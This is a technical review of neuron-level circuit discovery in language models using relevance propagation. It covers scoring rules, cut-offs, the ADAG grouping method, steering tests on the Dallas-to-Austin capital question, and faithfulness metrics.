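Many analyses need one score per neuron rather than one per neuron and token position. Li and Subramani add up the scores over all positions, as did Arora and colleagues when they plotted how neurons contribute to addition problems. Opposite contributions can then cancel, so a neuron that scores 2 at "Dallas" and −2 at the end of the question has a total of zero. Cancellation can also affect the numbers in LXT's example, since each is a net total over the whole residual stream at one token. The marker at the start of the text has negative relevance in later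 layers, and the documentation suggests that the model may use it as a scratch pad, but that negative total could include large positive and negative parts.

Averaging over prompts while keeping the positions separate requires each position to play the same role in every prompt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues could do this because their sentences followed fixed templates. It is harder with city names, because some take more tokens than others and shift everything after them.

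Averaging also favours general neurons. Arora and colleagues wrote fifty questions about state capitals. If only one was about Texas, a neuron that responded only to Texas would keep a fiftieth of its score in the average, while a neuron that responded to capitals in general would keep all of it. They traced each question separately, which avoids this.

### Scoring the connections

A list of neurons doesn't show which ones act through which others. To score a connection, Arora and colleagues treat the activation of the later neuron as the output quantity and run the backward pass from there. For a source neuron s and a target neuron t,

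connection score = vₛ × ∂vₜ/∂vₛ

This is the part of the target's activation that comes from the source. It doesn't yet show how much the connection matters for the answer, since the target itself may hardly matter. Arora and colleagues therefore divide by the target's activation, which gives the source's share of it, and multiply by the target's relevance Rₜ. They call the result attribution flow:

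flow = (connection score / vₜ) × Rₜ

With unpaired scoring, Rₜ is vₜ times the target's coefficient cₜ, so vₜ cancels:

flow = vₛ × ∂vₜ/∂vₛ × cₜ

By the chain rule, the flow is the part of the source's relevance that passes through the target. The flow also has the right sign when the target's activation is negative. If such a target has positive relevance, a source that makes its activation more negative helps the answer, so the source gets a positive flow even though its connection score is negative.

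In the example with three invented neurons, the Austin neuron's activation of 5 is the sum of 2 from the Texas neuron and 3 from the capital neuron. The capital neuron's activation of 3 is the sum of 1 from the Texas neuron and 2 from the words of the question. The Austin neuron directly adds 5 points to the logit, the capital neuron adds 3, and the Texas neuron adds none, for a logit of 8.

| Connection | Share of target's activation | Target's relevance | Flow |
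|---|---|---|---|
| Texas → capital | 1 of 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Texas → Austin | 2 of 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Capital → Austin | 3 of 5 | 5 | 3 |

The Texas neuron's relevance is 4, the sum of its two flows. The capital neuron sends 3 through the Austin neuron and 3 directly to the logit, so its relevance is 6.

### Direct and total effects

These flows count only direct effects. The Texas neuron also affects the Austin neuron through the capital neuron, which raises its total contribution to the Austin neuron's activation from 2 to 3. If we used total effects for connections, the flows into the Austin neuron would be 3 and 3, which add up to 6, more than the Austin neuron's relevance of 5.

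Arora and colleagues isolate direct effects by stopping the gradients at every MLP block between the source and the target. Gradients can still pass through attention heads, so a direct effect may pass through attention but not through any other neuron. In their tests, selecting connections by direct effect gave better connections than selecting them by total effect.

Arora and colleagues score the neurons themselves by their total effects. Yao and colleagues use direct effects here too, and acknowledge that either choice skews the scores. Direct scores undervalue neurons that work through later MLP blocks, while total scores count some relevance twice. In the invented example, the direct scores are 0 for Texas, 3 for capital and 5 for Austin, which add up to the logit of 8. The total scores are 4, 6 and 5, which add up to 15.

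Yao and colleagues tried both on the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 neurons in the final agreement circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings, so the choice made little difference to their conclusions.

The choice between direct and total effects would probably matter more for the Dallas question. A neuron that represents Texas may contribute to "Austin" only through later neurons that map the state to its capital. Like the invented Texas neuron, it could have a direct score of zero despite being essential to the answer. Total effects are therefore safer for finding neurons that supply an intermediate step.

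### What the scores cost to compute

Paired scoring takes as many passes as attribution patching, while unpaired scoring needs one forward pass instead of two. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients at several points between two inputs or activations, took ten backward passes in Arora and colleagues' experiments and five in Li and Subramani's.

Scoring connections takes more computation than scoring neurons, because each target neuron needs its own backward pass, which scores all the connections into that target. In one experiment, Arora and colleagues considered the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to about 500,000 connections between them. Scoring these connections requires around 1,000 backward passes per example, while scoring the neurons requires only one.

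Their first program made these gradient calls one after another, which left much of the hardware's capacity unused. For the ADAG paper, Arora and colleagues rewrote it to compute many gradients together and process several prompts at once. The new version traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in about six hours on four GPUs, or just under nine seconds of GPU time per problem.

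## How high must a neuron score to count as part of the circuit?

Relevance propagation gives almost every neuron a score, and most scores are close to zero. To turn the scores into a circuit, researchers rank the neurons and keep those above a cut-off. For a single prompt, most cut-off rules in use take neurons from the top of the same ranking and differ only in how many they take. The choice of rule matters more when researchers compare prompts, because each rule holds a different quantity constant across them.

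### A fraction of the output score

For the capital questions, Arora and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.5% of the output quantity:

cut-off = 0.005 × (sum of the five largest logits)

If the five logits sum to 100, the cut-off is 0.5, so a neuron that contributes 0.6 points is in the circuit. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the cut-off.

Under this rule, the size of the circuit depends on how the relevance is spread across neurons. For example, suppose two invented questions both have a summed logit of 100. In question A, 20 neurons score 3 and another 80 score 0.4. In question B, 10 neurons score 3 and another 100 score 0.6. The other neurons score almost nothing.

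| Rule | Neurons kept, question A | Neurons kept, question B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.005 of the summed logits | 20 | 110 |
| Top 50 neurons | 50 | 50 |
| Top 1% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 4,588 | 4,588 |
| Score of at least 1 | 20 | 10 |

The relative rule makes the circuit for question B more than five times as large as the one for question A. That is fine if the model really uses more neurons for question B. But the rule also drops the 80 neurons that score 0.4 in question A. If they all act directly on the logits, so that nothing is counted twice, they contribute 32 points in total, compared with 60 from the 20 neurons in the circuit. Removing any one of the 80 probably wouldn't change the model's answer, but removing all of them might.

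Real prompts also differ in how concentrated the relevance is. Arora and colleagues asked the model for the opposites of words such as "big" in nine languages. On the Hindi prompts, a single neuron in the last layer averaged 24% of the output score. Among the neurons they list as specific to Italian, the highest-scoring one averaged about 2%.

A cut-off based on raw logits can also change when the model's probabilities stay the same. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose an attention head raises every logit by 10 and changes nothing else. The sum of the top five rises from 100 to 150, and the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The circuit for question B shrinks from 110 neurons to 10, although the neurons' scores and the model's probabilities are the same.

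A relative cut-off works even less well when the output quantity is a logit difference. If the logit for "Austin" is 10 higher than the logit for "Springfield", a 0.5% cut-off is 0.05. If the difference is only 0.1, the cut-off falls to 0.0005 and could include thousands of neurons.

Neurons near the cut-off can also pass on one prompt and fail on the next. In the ADAG paper, this affects how Arora and colleagues group neurons that play similar roles. They compare two neurons only on prompts where both passed, and give a pair that never passed together a similarity of zero. Two neurons that do the same job on different prompts can therefore look unrelated.

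### A fixed number, a percentage or an absolute score

In their experiments on subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over 300 pairs of sentences and kept the k highest-scoring neurons, for many values of k. Fixing the number makes it easier to compare two scoring methods fairly, since a larger circuit usually preserves more of the model's behaviour. But it also gives every prompt or task the same number of neurons, even if some need more than others. In question A, a top-50 rule keeps the 20 strong neurons and 30 of the 80 that tie at 0.4, but leaves out the other 50.

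Connections need a cut-off too. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues kept the strongest connections and dropped any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing connections. They needed about 100,000 connections to preserve over 80% of the model's behaviour. So even a circuit with few enough neurons for a person to read through can have far too many connections.

Li and Subramani kept the top K% of nodes on each prompt, with K set to 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30. Using a percentage lets them apply the same settings to models of different sizes, and to both neurons and larger components, but the resulting circuits vary widely in size. One percent of the 234 components in Gemma 2 2B is two components, while 1% of the neurons in Llama 3.2 3B is about 2,294 neurons, nine times as many as in the Dallas circuit, which comes from a larger model. Many of their main results use K = 10%,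 or about 22,900 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B. Where the two papers' findings about neuron circuits differ, part of the reason may be that the circuits are such different sizes.

An absolute cut-off keeps every neuron whose score exceeds a fixed value. It is easiest to interpret when the output quantity is a logit difference. A neuron that adds 0.5 to the difference between "Austin" and "Springfield" multiplies the odds of "Austin" over "Springfield" by e^0.5, or about 1.65, however large the total difference is. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't affect which neurons are kept. Using the same cut-off everywhere is only justified if a given score means the same thing on every prompt and in every model, which is doubtful for models whose logits are on different scales.

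### Neurons that recur across prompts

Li and Subramani use a consensus rule to get one circuit for a whole task. They find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keep the neurons that appear in at least P% of those circuits.

The consensus rule can give a very different result from averaging the scores. Suppose one neuron scores 20 on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest, while another scores 1 on every prompt. The first has the higher average, 2 compared with 1. With P = 50%, the consensus rule drops the first neuron and keeps the second, as long as a score of 1 is enough to pass on at least half of the prompts.

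The consensus rule suits tasks that the model performs the same way every time, and factual questions are a poor fit. Averaging over questions about many states already favours general neurons, but it still leaves a neuron that represents Texas with a small score. The consensus rule would exclude that neuron at every value of P that Li and Subramani tried.

Li and Subramani varied P from 50% to 100% and report their main results at 50%. At stricter settings, the neurons that recurred made up almost none of each prompt's circuit, and at 100% the task circuits were nearly empty. The circuits also appeared less important at P = 85%, where ablating them lowered accuracy by between 5 and 19 points more than ablating the same number of random neurons, compared with about 51 points more at P = 50%. Li and Subramani had a sensible reason for choosing 50%, and they publish the other settings, but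 someone who saw only the results at 85% would think much less of neuron circuits.

### Negative scores and the published formula

Arora and colleagues' printed formula for their relative cut-off keeps a neuron only if its score is at least 0.005 times the summed logits. If that sum is positive, the circuit would omit every neuron with a negative score, meaning every neuron that lowers the output. The accompanying text instead describes the rule as a minimum of 0.5% in "absolute score".

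Their results match the text. On addition problems, one last-layer neuron in the published circuits averaged −1.77% of the output score when the sum ended in 2, and about zero otherwise. On the antonym questions, a neuron in layer 12 averaged −4.63% on English prompts. The printed formula would have excluded both neurons from the circuits. Arora and colleagues say they used the same procedure for these tasks as for the capital questions.

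In *TransluceAI/circuits*, the documentation for the paper's code, Arora and Wu list a cut-off of 0.005 but don't mention the sign. The negative averages are better evidence, and they imply that the researchers compared the absolute value of each score with the cut-off. The ADAG paper again describes the rule as if it were one-sided, so anyone who reimplements the method from the formulas could get different circuits.

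The difference matters when researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. If the circuit contains only neurons that support the answer, they ablate all the inhibitory neurons. The answer's score can then rise above its original value, which makes the circuit look more than complete even though it lacks the inhibitory part of the mechanism.

### The 12 neurons removed by hand

The 12 always-active neurons that Arora and colleagues removed by hand had passed the cut-off. Each is in a different layer, between layers 2 and 23. The researchers argue that such neurons don't seem to provide useful information about a specific task. The code stores the list as a "blacklist", and the example settings from Arora and Wu switch it on.

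Using this list slightly weakens the claim that the method discovers circuits automatically. The list is the same for every question, so the researchers couldn't adjust it to make a particular circuit look better. But it identifies neurons by their layer and number in one model, so to use the method in the same way on another model, someone has to inspect that model's circuits and draw up a new list. The ADAG paper describes its pipeline as fully automated, which is true only once such a list exists.

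More seriously, a neuron can be active all the time and still be necessary. These 12 passed the cut-off, so by the method's measure each supplied a noticeable part of the output. Some of them may keep the residual stream in a range in which later layers work properly. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to find what is distinctive about a question, but the circuit then omits neurons that scored highly for the answer. Researchers could also replace the hand-picked list with a reversed consensus rule, such as excluding any neuron that appears in over 90% of the circuits for unrelated tasks.

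### Pruning the least relevant parts first

A researcher can also start from the whole model and remove parts until its performance suffers. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) do this with LRP in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*. They average the relevance of each part, which can be a neuron, an attention head or an individual weight, over a set of prompts that produce the behaviour. They then set parts to zero, starting with the lowest scores, for as long as the model's performance on the task stays above a chosen level. The remaining parts are the circuit. Since this method removes a part at every token position, the same circuit applies to all prompts for the task.

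If the researchers compute the scores only once, removing the lowest-scoring neurons leaves the same set as keeping the highest-scoring ones. The two methods differ in how the researchers decide where to stop. In question A, removing the 80 neurons that score 0.4 would lower the output by about 32 points. A researcher who prunes gradually would see the output fall and could stop partway, while one who applies a cut-off of 0.5 would remove all 80 without seeing the effect first.

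Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues tested the method on Llama and OPT models and report that it is especially effective at extracting circuits. Their main example is indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The answer is already in the prompt, so success here is weak evidence that pruning can isolate the neurons that supply a stored fact.

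Negative scores also cause a problem for pruning. Read literally, the formula from Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues sorts the parts by signed relevance, so pruning first removes those that most oppose the behaviour. Removing them may improve the model's performance on the task, so pruning can continue for longer. The final circuit would then consist mostly of parts that support the answer, as it would under a one-sided cut-off.

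### Is there a principled cut-off?

No one seems to have derived a cut-off from theory. Arora and colleagues give no derivation of 0.005, and the alternatives mostly replace one choice with another. A researcher could instead keep adding neurons until their scores reach 80% of the total. This would include many small contributions when they matter together, but the researcher would still have to choose the 80%. Summing total-effect scores also counts some relevance several times, so reaching 80% of the total wouldn't mean accounting for 80% of the answer.

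Paper Notes' *global information thresholding for sufficient and necessary circuits* summarises a method in which the researcher specifies how much of the behaviour to retain. The method then sets a single cut-off for the absolute scores of connections and repairs gaps in the resulting circuit. This seems an improvement, because it is easier to justify preserving 90% of a behaviour than keeping 257 neurons, although the researcher still has to choose the percentage.

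*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes training a mask, a set of on/off switches, instead of ranking features. The mask covers the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active components. A trained mask can reflect how features work together, which a ranking of individual scores can't. The researchers found this significantly more effective than thresholding attribution scores, but it requires an optimisation run and presumably a setting for how strongly to favour small circuits.

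Because there is no natural cut-off, it is best to report results over a range of circuit sizes. One scoring method may be better at 100 neurons and another at 1,000, so a comparison at a single size can favour either. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues plot how much of the model's behaviour the circuit preserves as it grows. They also use the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests for circuit-finding methods, which averages its scores over many circuit sizes.

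For the capital questions, 0.005 was the only cut-off used, so it is unclear how many of the 257 neurons only just passed, or whether a cut-off of 0.0025 would have added a few neurons or several hundred. Checking this would take little extra computation, because the neurons already have their scores.

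## Which neurons does the method find when a model names a state capital?

Arora and colleagues wrote fifty questions, including the Dallas question, to test whether a neuron circuit would reveal the separate steps of a two-step answer. Each question names a city that isn't a state capital. They traced every question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with unpaired scores and the 0.5% cut-off, then looked closely at the 257 neurons they found for Dallas.

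The descriptions used to interpret these neurons come from Transluce, an AI research lab that published them in 2024. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and a second model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each one. Transluce kept the candidate that gave the best predictions. Each neuron has separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, because it often responds to different things in the two cases.

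### The six groups

Arora and colleagues picked out 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups. In the table, L23/N8079 means neuron 8079 in layer 23. The layers run from 0 to 31.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | L0/N12136 (mainly Houston), L5/N8659 (various places in Texas) |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | L6/N10965, L21/N3093 |
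| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | L2/N5246 ("state" in several languages), L19/N4478 (statehood) |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | L4/N13489 ("capital" in several languages), L19/N2520 (Washington, D.C.) |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | L23/N8079 (the word "is" when referring to state capitals) |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | L30/N8371 (words ending in "un") |

The neurons appear in roughly the order you would expect if the model works in two steps. The Dallas neurons come early, the neurons for saying a capital come late, and the neurons for saying Austin are in the last two layers. However, one of the Texas neurons is in layer 21, after the first "say a capital" neuron in layer 17.

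However, 14 of the 23 neurons are in the Dallas, state and capital groups, and all three words are in the question. Any model given the question presumably has neurons that respond to those words, whether or not it reasons in two steps. The other nine neurons are more interesting, but only the two Texas neurons represent something that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

The selection also makes the circuit look tidier than it is. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons, only 9% of those that passed the cut-off, because their descriptions made sense. The other 234 may do something harder to describe, or something that doesn't fit the two-step account. It is unclear what share of the answer's score comes from the 23 neurons.

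Even the chosen descriptions are rough. A neuron described as responding mainly to Houston is in the Dallas group, and one for words ending in "un" is in the group for saying Austin. These choices are defensible, because Houston is another large city in Texas and a description written from a sample of texts can easily miss what a neuron does on a particular question. But the group names are partly the researchers' interpretation, so the researchers have to change the neurons to test whether the groups do what their names suggest.

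### Steering the groups

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues steered each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and the new answers fitted the groups' names. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. One would expect this if those neurons determine which state the model uses and other neurons make it name a capital.

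Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. The word "state" may add little once the model has "capital" and "Dallas", or other neurons may have the same effect. So a neuron can pass the cut-off and have a sensible description but have little visible effect on the answer.

The researchers chose a factor between −4 and 4 for each group, which weakens the test because this makes it easier to find one that changes the answer in the expected direction than if the factor were fixed in advance. Negative factors are also hard to interpret for this kind of neuron. If a neuron's activation is −3, a factor of −4 changes it to 12, which replaces the neuron's usual contribution with one four times as large and opposite in sign. The result shows that the neuron can change the answer, but not how much the model relied on it. A factor of zero is a better test of that.

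### One neuron that decides between the capital and the state

The experiment on L23/N8079 is more convincing. This neuron had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues steered it on all fifty questions by multiplying its activation by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, so the activation never changed sign or more than doubled. For each question they recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city, such as "Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas".

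On most of the questions, steering this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state. If the model answers "Texas" once this neuron changes, it must have had information about the intermediate step, which is the state.

This doesn't prove that the model used "Texas" to get to "Austin". It could have a shortcut from Dallas to Austin and a separate association between Dallas and Texas. Weakening the shortcut would then leave the association with Texas to determine the answer. The Texas group is better evidence, because suppressing it changed which capital the model named. But that result comes from one question and a factor chosen for the purpose.

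L23/N8079 has much the same effect on questions about many different states, so it also can't be where the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. It seems to help the model give a capital rather than a state, while something else determines which capital. In this respect it resembles the country-promoting heads that Chughtai and colleagues found. Paired scoring with a second question about Chicago might have missed this neuron.

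The neurons that supply "Austin" are less well understood. The three in the last two layers may only convert an answer the model has already computed into the right token. None of the six groups corresponds to the lookup from Texas to Austin, the fact one would most like to locate. That lookup could depend on some of the 234 neurons that Arora and colleagues left out, or on attention heads.

Arora and colleagues also report no test, in the main text or appendices, of whether the circuit is enough to answer the capital questions, though they ran one for subject-verb agreement. The steering experiments show that some of the 257 neurons affect the answer, but they don't show that the circuit contains most of what the model needs to produce it.

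### Grouping the neurons automatically

In the April 2026 ADAG paper, Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis without choosing or grouping neurons by hand. They also replaced the standard neuron descriptions, which rely largely on the text around where a neuron activates most strongly. In a sample of neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the relevant information came from further back.

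ADAG instead gives each neuron two profiles for each question. The input profile records how much of the neuron's activation comes from each question token, and the output profile records how much the neuron contributes to each of the five most likely next tokens. Two neurons that both raise "Austin" have different input profiles if one gets its activation from "Dallas" and the other from "capital".

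To decide which neurons belong together, the program computes the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles. This measure is 1 if two profiles have the same shape and −1 if they are opposites. The program replaces negative values with zero and combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input × output / (input + output)

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, their output similarity may be negative, in which case the combined similarity is zero even if both respond to "Dallas". The program averages the combined similarity over the questions on which both neurons passed the cut-off. It then groups the neurons with spectral clustering, a standard method for splitting a network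 of similarities into tightly connected parts. The researchers chose the number of groups themselves, setting it at 64.

When the method sorted neurons into 64 groups, the share of pairs within a group that had opposite effects on every output rounded to 0.0%, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a common clustering method. But the groups weren't sharply separated. Their average silhouette score was only 0.19, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and about 0 means overlapping ones, so many neurons could probably have gone into a neighbouring group almost as easily.

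Language models then describe the groups. One model writes several descriptions of a group's input profile, and another predicts the profile from each description. The program keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values. The same steps produce a description of the output profile. A third model then condenses the two descriptions into a short label, such as "capital city first token".

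Arora and colleagues tested this step on groups that people had put together for the Dallas circuit, in a version with eight groups instead of six. For input profiles, an expert's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.779 and the automatic ones 0.774. For output profiles, the figures were 0.648 and 0.812. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic method, because it chose the best of 20 attempts using the same score as the comparison. The automatic method's weakest result was a correlation of 0.437 for the inputs of the "say Austin" group.

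The labels also warrant some caution, because the paper lists the groups twice, once with the steering results and once with the full descriptions, and the labels don't always match. Group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other. Group 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in one and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other, where "not" marks a group that suppresses something. Some of the longer descriptions are garbled, such as the one for the inputs of the Dallas–Texas group, which includes "hard drinks" and Virginia Beach.

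### Removing the automatic groups

For the steering tests, Arora and colleagues set each group's activations to zero, so they didn't have to choose a factor for each group. They published results for three questions, whose correct answers are Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta. The first row of the table gives the model's usual answer to the Dallas question. For the other two questions, it gives the approximate result of removing a group that had little effect.

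| Group removed | Austin question | Sacramento question | Atlanta question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one with little effect | Austin 96.5% | Sacramento about 94% | Georgia about 63%, Atlanta about 34% |
| Capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% | California 87.1%, CA 3.8% | Georgia 96.5%, GA 0.8% |
| The group for the city and its state | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% | Sacramento 89.1%, Los 7.3% | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5%, Columbia 4.9% |
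| State name bias | Austin 94.1%, The 2.8% | Sacramento 74.2%, Los 14.6% | Atlanta 43.6%, Georgia 34.0% |

When the researchers remove the capital-city group, the model gives the name of the state on all three questions. This agrees with the result for L23/N8079, and here no one chose the neurons or the steering strength to fit the expected result. It is probably the best evidence in either paper that these circuits contain neurons with an identifiable function.

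The results for the first step are more mixed. Removing the Dallas–Texas group cuts the odds of "Austin" from about 28 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. Much of the lost probability goes to "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta". "Oklahoma" is also the first word of Oklahoma City, the state's capital. The model therefore still seems to produce the name of a capital, but with less certainty about the state, as it did when Arora and colleagues suppressed the smaller Texas group.

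But "Austin" remains the top answer. If the model had lost all information about Dallas and Texas, "Austin" would have been one of fifty candidate capitals and should have had a probability of a few percent. Its probability is 52.7%, so much of the information must be reaching the output in some other way, perhaps through neurons in other groups, neurons that missed the cut-off, or attention heads that read directly from "Dallas". On the Sacramento question, removing the "Los Angeles California" group has almost no effect. The Atlanta question fits the two-step account better. Removing the "Georgia Savannah" group cuts the probability of "Atlanta" from about 34% to 5.5% and raises that of "Columbia", the capital of neighbouring South Carolina.

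The automatic grouping also separates the two steps less cleanly than the hand-picked groups do. It labels the relevant group "Dallas Texas", which suggests that the group mixes neurons for the city with neurons for the state. Removing the whole group shows that the answer depends on information about the place, but not that the model first derives "Texas" and then uses it, because the result would be the same if the model went directly from Dallas to Austin.

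The paper gives steering results for 25 groups on the Dallas question. Removing the group called "capital city initiation" lowered "Austin" to 87.9%. Apart from that group and the two just discussed, removing a group left "Austin" between 94.1% and 98.4%. These results serve as a kind of control, showing that removing a group of high-scoring neurons doesn't usually disrupt the answer. They also show that much of the circuit has no clear function when groups are tested one at a time. Several of the groups with little effect are labeled with other places, such as Hawaii, Iowa and Las Vegas.

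Eleven of the 25 groups are labeled as suppressing something, usually the names of capitals or states. None of the six hand-picked groups has such a label. The chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin therefore leaves out much of what the method found, although most of the suppressing groups had little effect on their own.

The "state name bias" group is a more useful case because its label implies a result that the researchers could check. The model seems to get the Atlanta question wrong by default, answering "Georgia". Removing the group lowers "Georgia" to 34.0% and makes "Atlanta" the top answer, as the label would suggest. But on the Sacramento question, removing the same group mostly raises "Los", presumably the start of "Los Angeles", which the label gives no reason to expect.

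### How the circuit compares with Anthropic's

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the same question in a version of Claude Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the output of the model's MLP blocks with few active units. Each unit reads from one layer and can contribute to several later ones. The researchers then grouped these units by hand. According to Arora and colleagues, this circuit had the same two steps, and the six groups they found in Llama match Anthropic's categories.

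The match with the Anthropic study is encouraging, but less striking than Arora and colleagues suggest. They point out that both the model and the units are different, but they set out to replicate that study and knew its categories when they chose 23 neurons from 257. Someone looking for neurons about Texas and neurons about capitals is likely to find some. The match would mean more if they had sorted the neurons without knowing what Anthropic had found.

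Steering provides a fairer comparison because the model's answers don't depend on the groups' names. *The Residual Stream*, from Neuronpedia, a website with circuit-tracing tools, describes an experiment on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Suppressing the "capital" step in the circuit changes the answer to "Texas". Removing ADAG's capital-city group has the same effect in Llama.

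In the ADAG paper, Arora and colleagues also traced the questions in a larger model, Qwen3 32B, but the results are less similar. Qwen gives "Austin" a probability close to 100%, and they describe its circuit as cleaner than Llama's. Removing a group called "Austin Dallas capital" cuts the probability of "Austin" to 2.6%, a much larger effect than removing the Dallas–Texas group has in Llama. The most likely outputs become "O", "S" and "Sac", which look like the beginnings of other capitals. When the researchers remove the general group for capitals, the top outputs are a formatting mark (59.8%), "City" (19.3%) and "Dallas" (13.3%), rather than "Texas". This still suggests that the group helps the model name a capital, but it gives no sign that Texas is an intermediate step.

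In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) looked for the intermediate step on more questions, writing 100 two-step questions, half about US states and half about other countries. They traced these in Gemma 2 2B using transcoders that each cover one layer. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then described the units and grouped the descriptions. It produced a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of the 100 questions. On two of the other three, the relevant units were in the circuit but GPT-5 mini had missed them.

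GPT-5 mini was given the question and the model's most likely answers when it sorted the units, so it could have guessed from these that there should be a group for Texas. It was instructed to base the names on the unit descriptions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Patel and colleagues therefore also steered the groups. Setting a group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activations raised it, both on questions the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. The model can apparently represent the right state or country and still fail to name its capital.

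Together, these studies make it likely that several models represent the state when they answer this kind of question. The evidence that relevance propagation can find the neurons responsible is narrower. Arora and colleagues tested one neuron, L23/N8079, on all fifty questions. The rest of the evidence comes from detailed steering results on three questions in Llama and one in Qwen.

### Questions that need only one lookup

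The closest LRP example to a simple factual question is the ice bear experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, in which neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out for the answer "Arctic". They looked at the sentences that activated this neuron and also calculated which words it promotes directly, by converting the vector it adds to the residual stream into vocabulary scores. "Freezing" scored 1.07, "Arctic" 0.76, "skiing" 0.55 and "Rudolph" 0.39.

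This neuron seems to promote cold things in general. It would help the model say "Arctic", but would help just as much with a sentence about winter sports. To recall that ice bears live in the Arctic, the model must also rely on whatever activates this neuron when the prompt mentions ice bears, and on other neurons that make "Arctic" more likely than "freezing".

The neurons that Achtibat and colleagues used to change the answer also respond to topics. They found the one behind the candy store answer, number 5687 in layer 18, by tracing the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and". Another neuron, number 4104 in layer 17, responds to dryness, thirst and sand, and amplifying it changed the answer to "desert". These examples show that a single neuron can change a model's answer. But amplifying the candy neuron strongly enough might have the same effect on many unrelated prompts, so the examples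 give little evidence about how the model recalled the original fact. They are also reported without a success rate. A better test would be to switch off only the cold neuron, on many prompts about cold places and many about other places, and compare how often the answer changes.

It is unclear how much other LRP work exists on single-step facts. The documentation for LXT mentions labelling neurons and using "specialized knowledge neurons" to steer a model, but its worked example, about cats and dogs, doesn't test a stored fact. Yao and colleagues studied grammar. Li and Subramani used science questions, but their paired prompts make it hard to pick out the neurons that supply the fact.

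Researchers could easily get more evidence by tracing "What is the capital of Texas?" and comparing its circuit with the one for the Dallas question. If the model answers the Dallas question by first working out the state and then looking up its capital, the neurons for the second step should have high scores on both questions, and the Dallas neurons should be absent from the Texas circuit. If the two circuits shared little beyond general neurons such as L23/N8079, the model would more likely be using a shortcut from the city to the capital.

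## How is a circuit tested for faithfulness?

A high relevance score is only a reason to suspect that a neuron matters, so researchers test the whole circuit by ablation in the original model. They first ablate every neuron outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Then they restore those neurons and ablate the circuit. If the circuit is responsible for the behaviour, the model should still show it after the first ablation and lose it after the second.

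Arora and colleagues turn the results into two scores:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

completeness = (circuit ablated − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

Each term is the output quantity, such as a logit difference, averaged over a set of prompts. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

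For example, suppose the logit of "Austin" is 4.0 higher than the logit of "Springfield" in the full model, and 0.5 higher when every neuron is ablated. The circuit alone gives a difference of 3.65, and the rest of the model without the circuit gives 0.85. Then

faithfulness = (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.9

completeness = (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1

The subtraction matters because the model can slightly prefer "Austin" even without any working neurons. Without the subtraction, faithfulness would hardly change, at 0.91, but completeness would double to 0.21. In a test of MLP neurons, the attention heads keep running in every condition, so a faithfulness of 1 means only that the circuit can replace all the MLP neurons, not the whole model.

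Arora and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement, which has about 200 neurons, came close to the ideal on both scores when tested on 40 new pairs of sentences.

### Scores above 1 and misleading averages

Faithfulness can exceed 1. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) explain in *Sparse Transformer* that this happens when the ablated neurons on balance suppress the answer. A one-sided cut-off makes this more likely. If the circuit alone gave a logit difference of 4.7 in the example, its faithfulness would be 1.2. A score of 1.2 is no better than 0.8, because both circuits differ from the full model's behaviour by the same amount.

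A score of exactly 1 can also be misleading. If a circuit omits supporting neurons worth 0.7 points and suppressing neurons worth 0.7 points, the two omissions cancel out.

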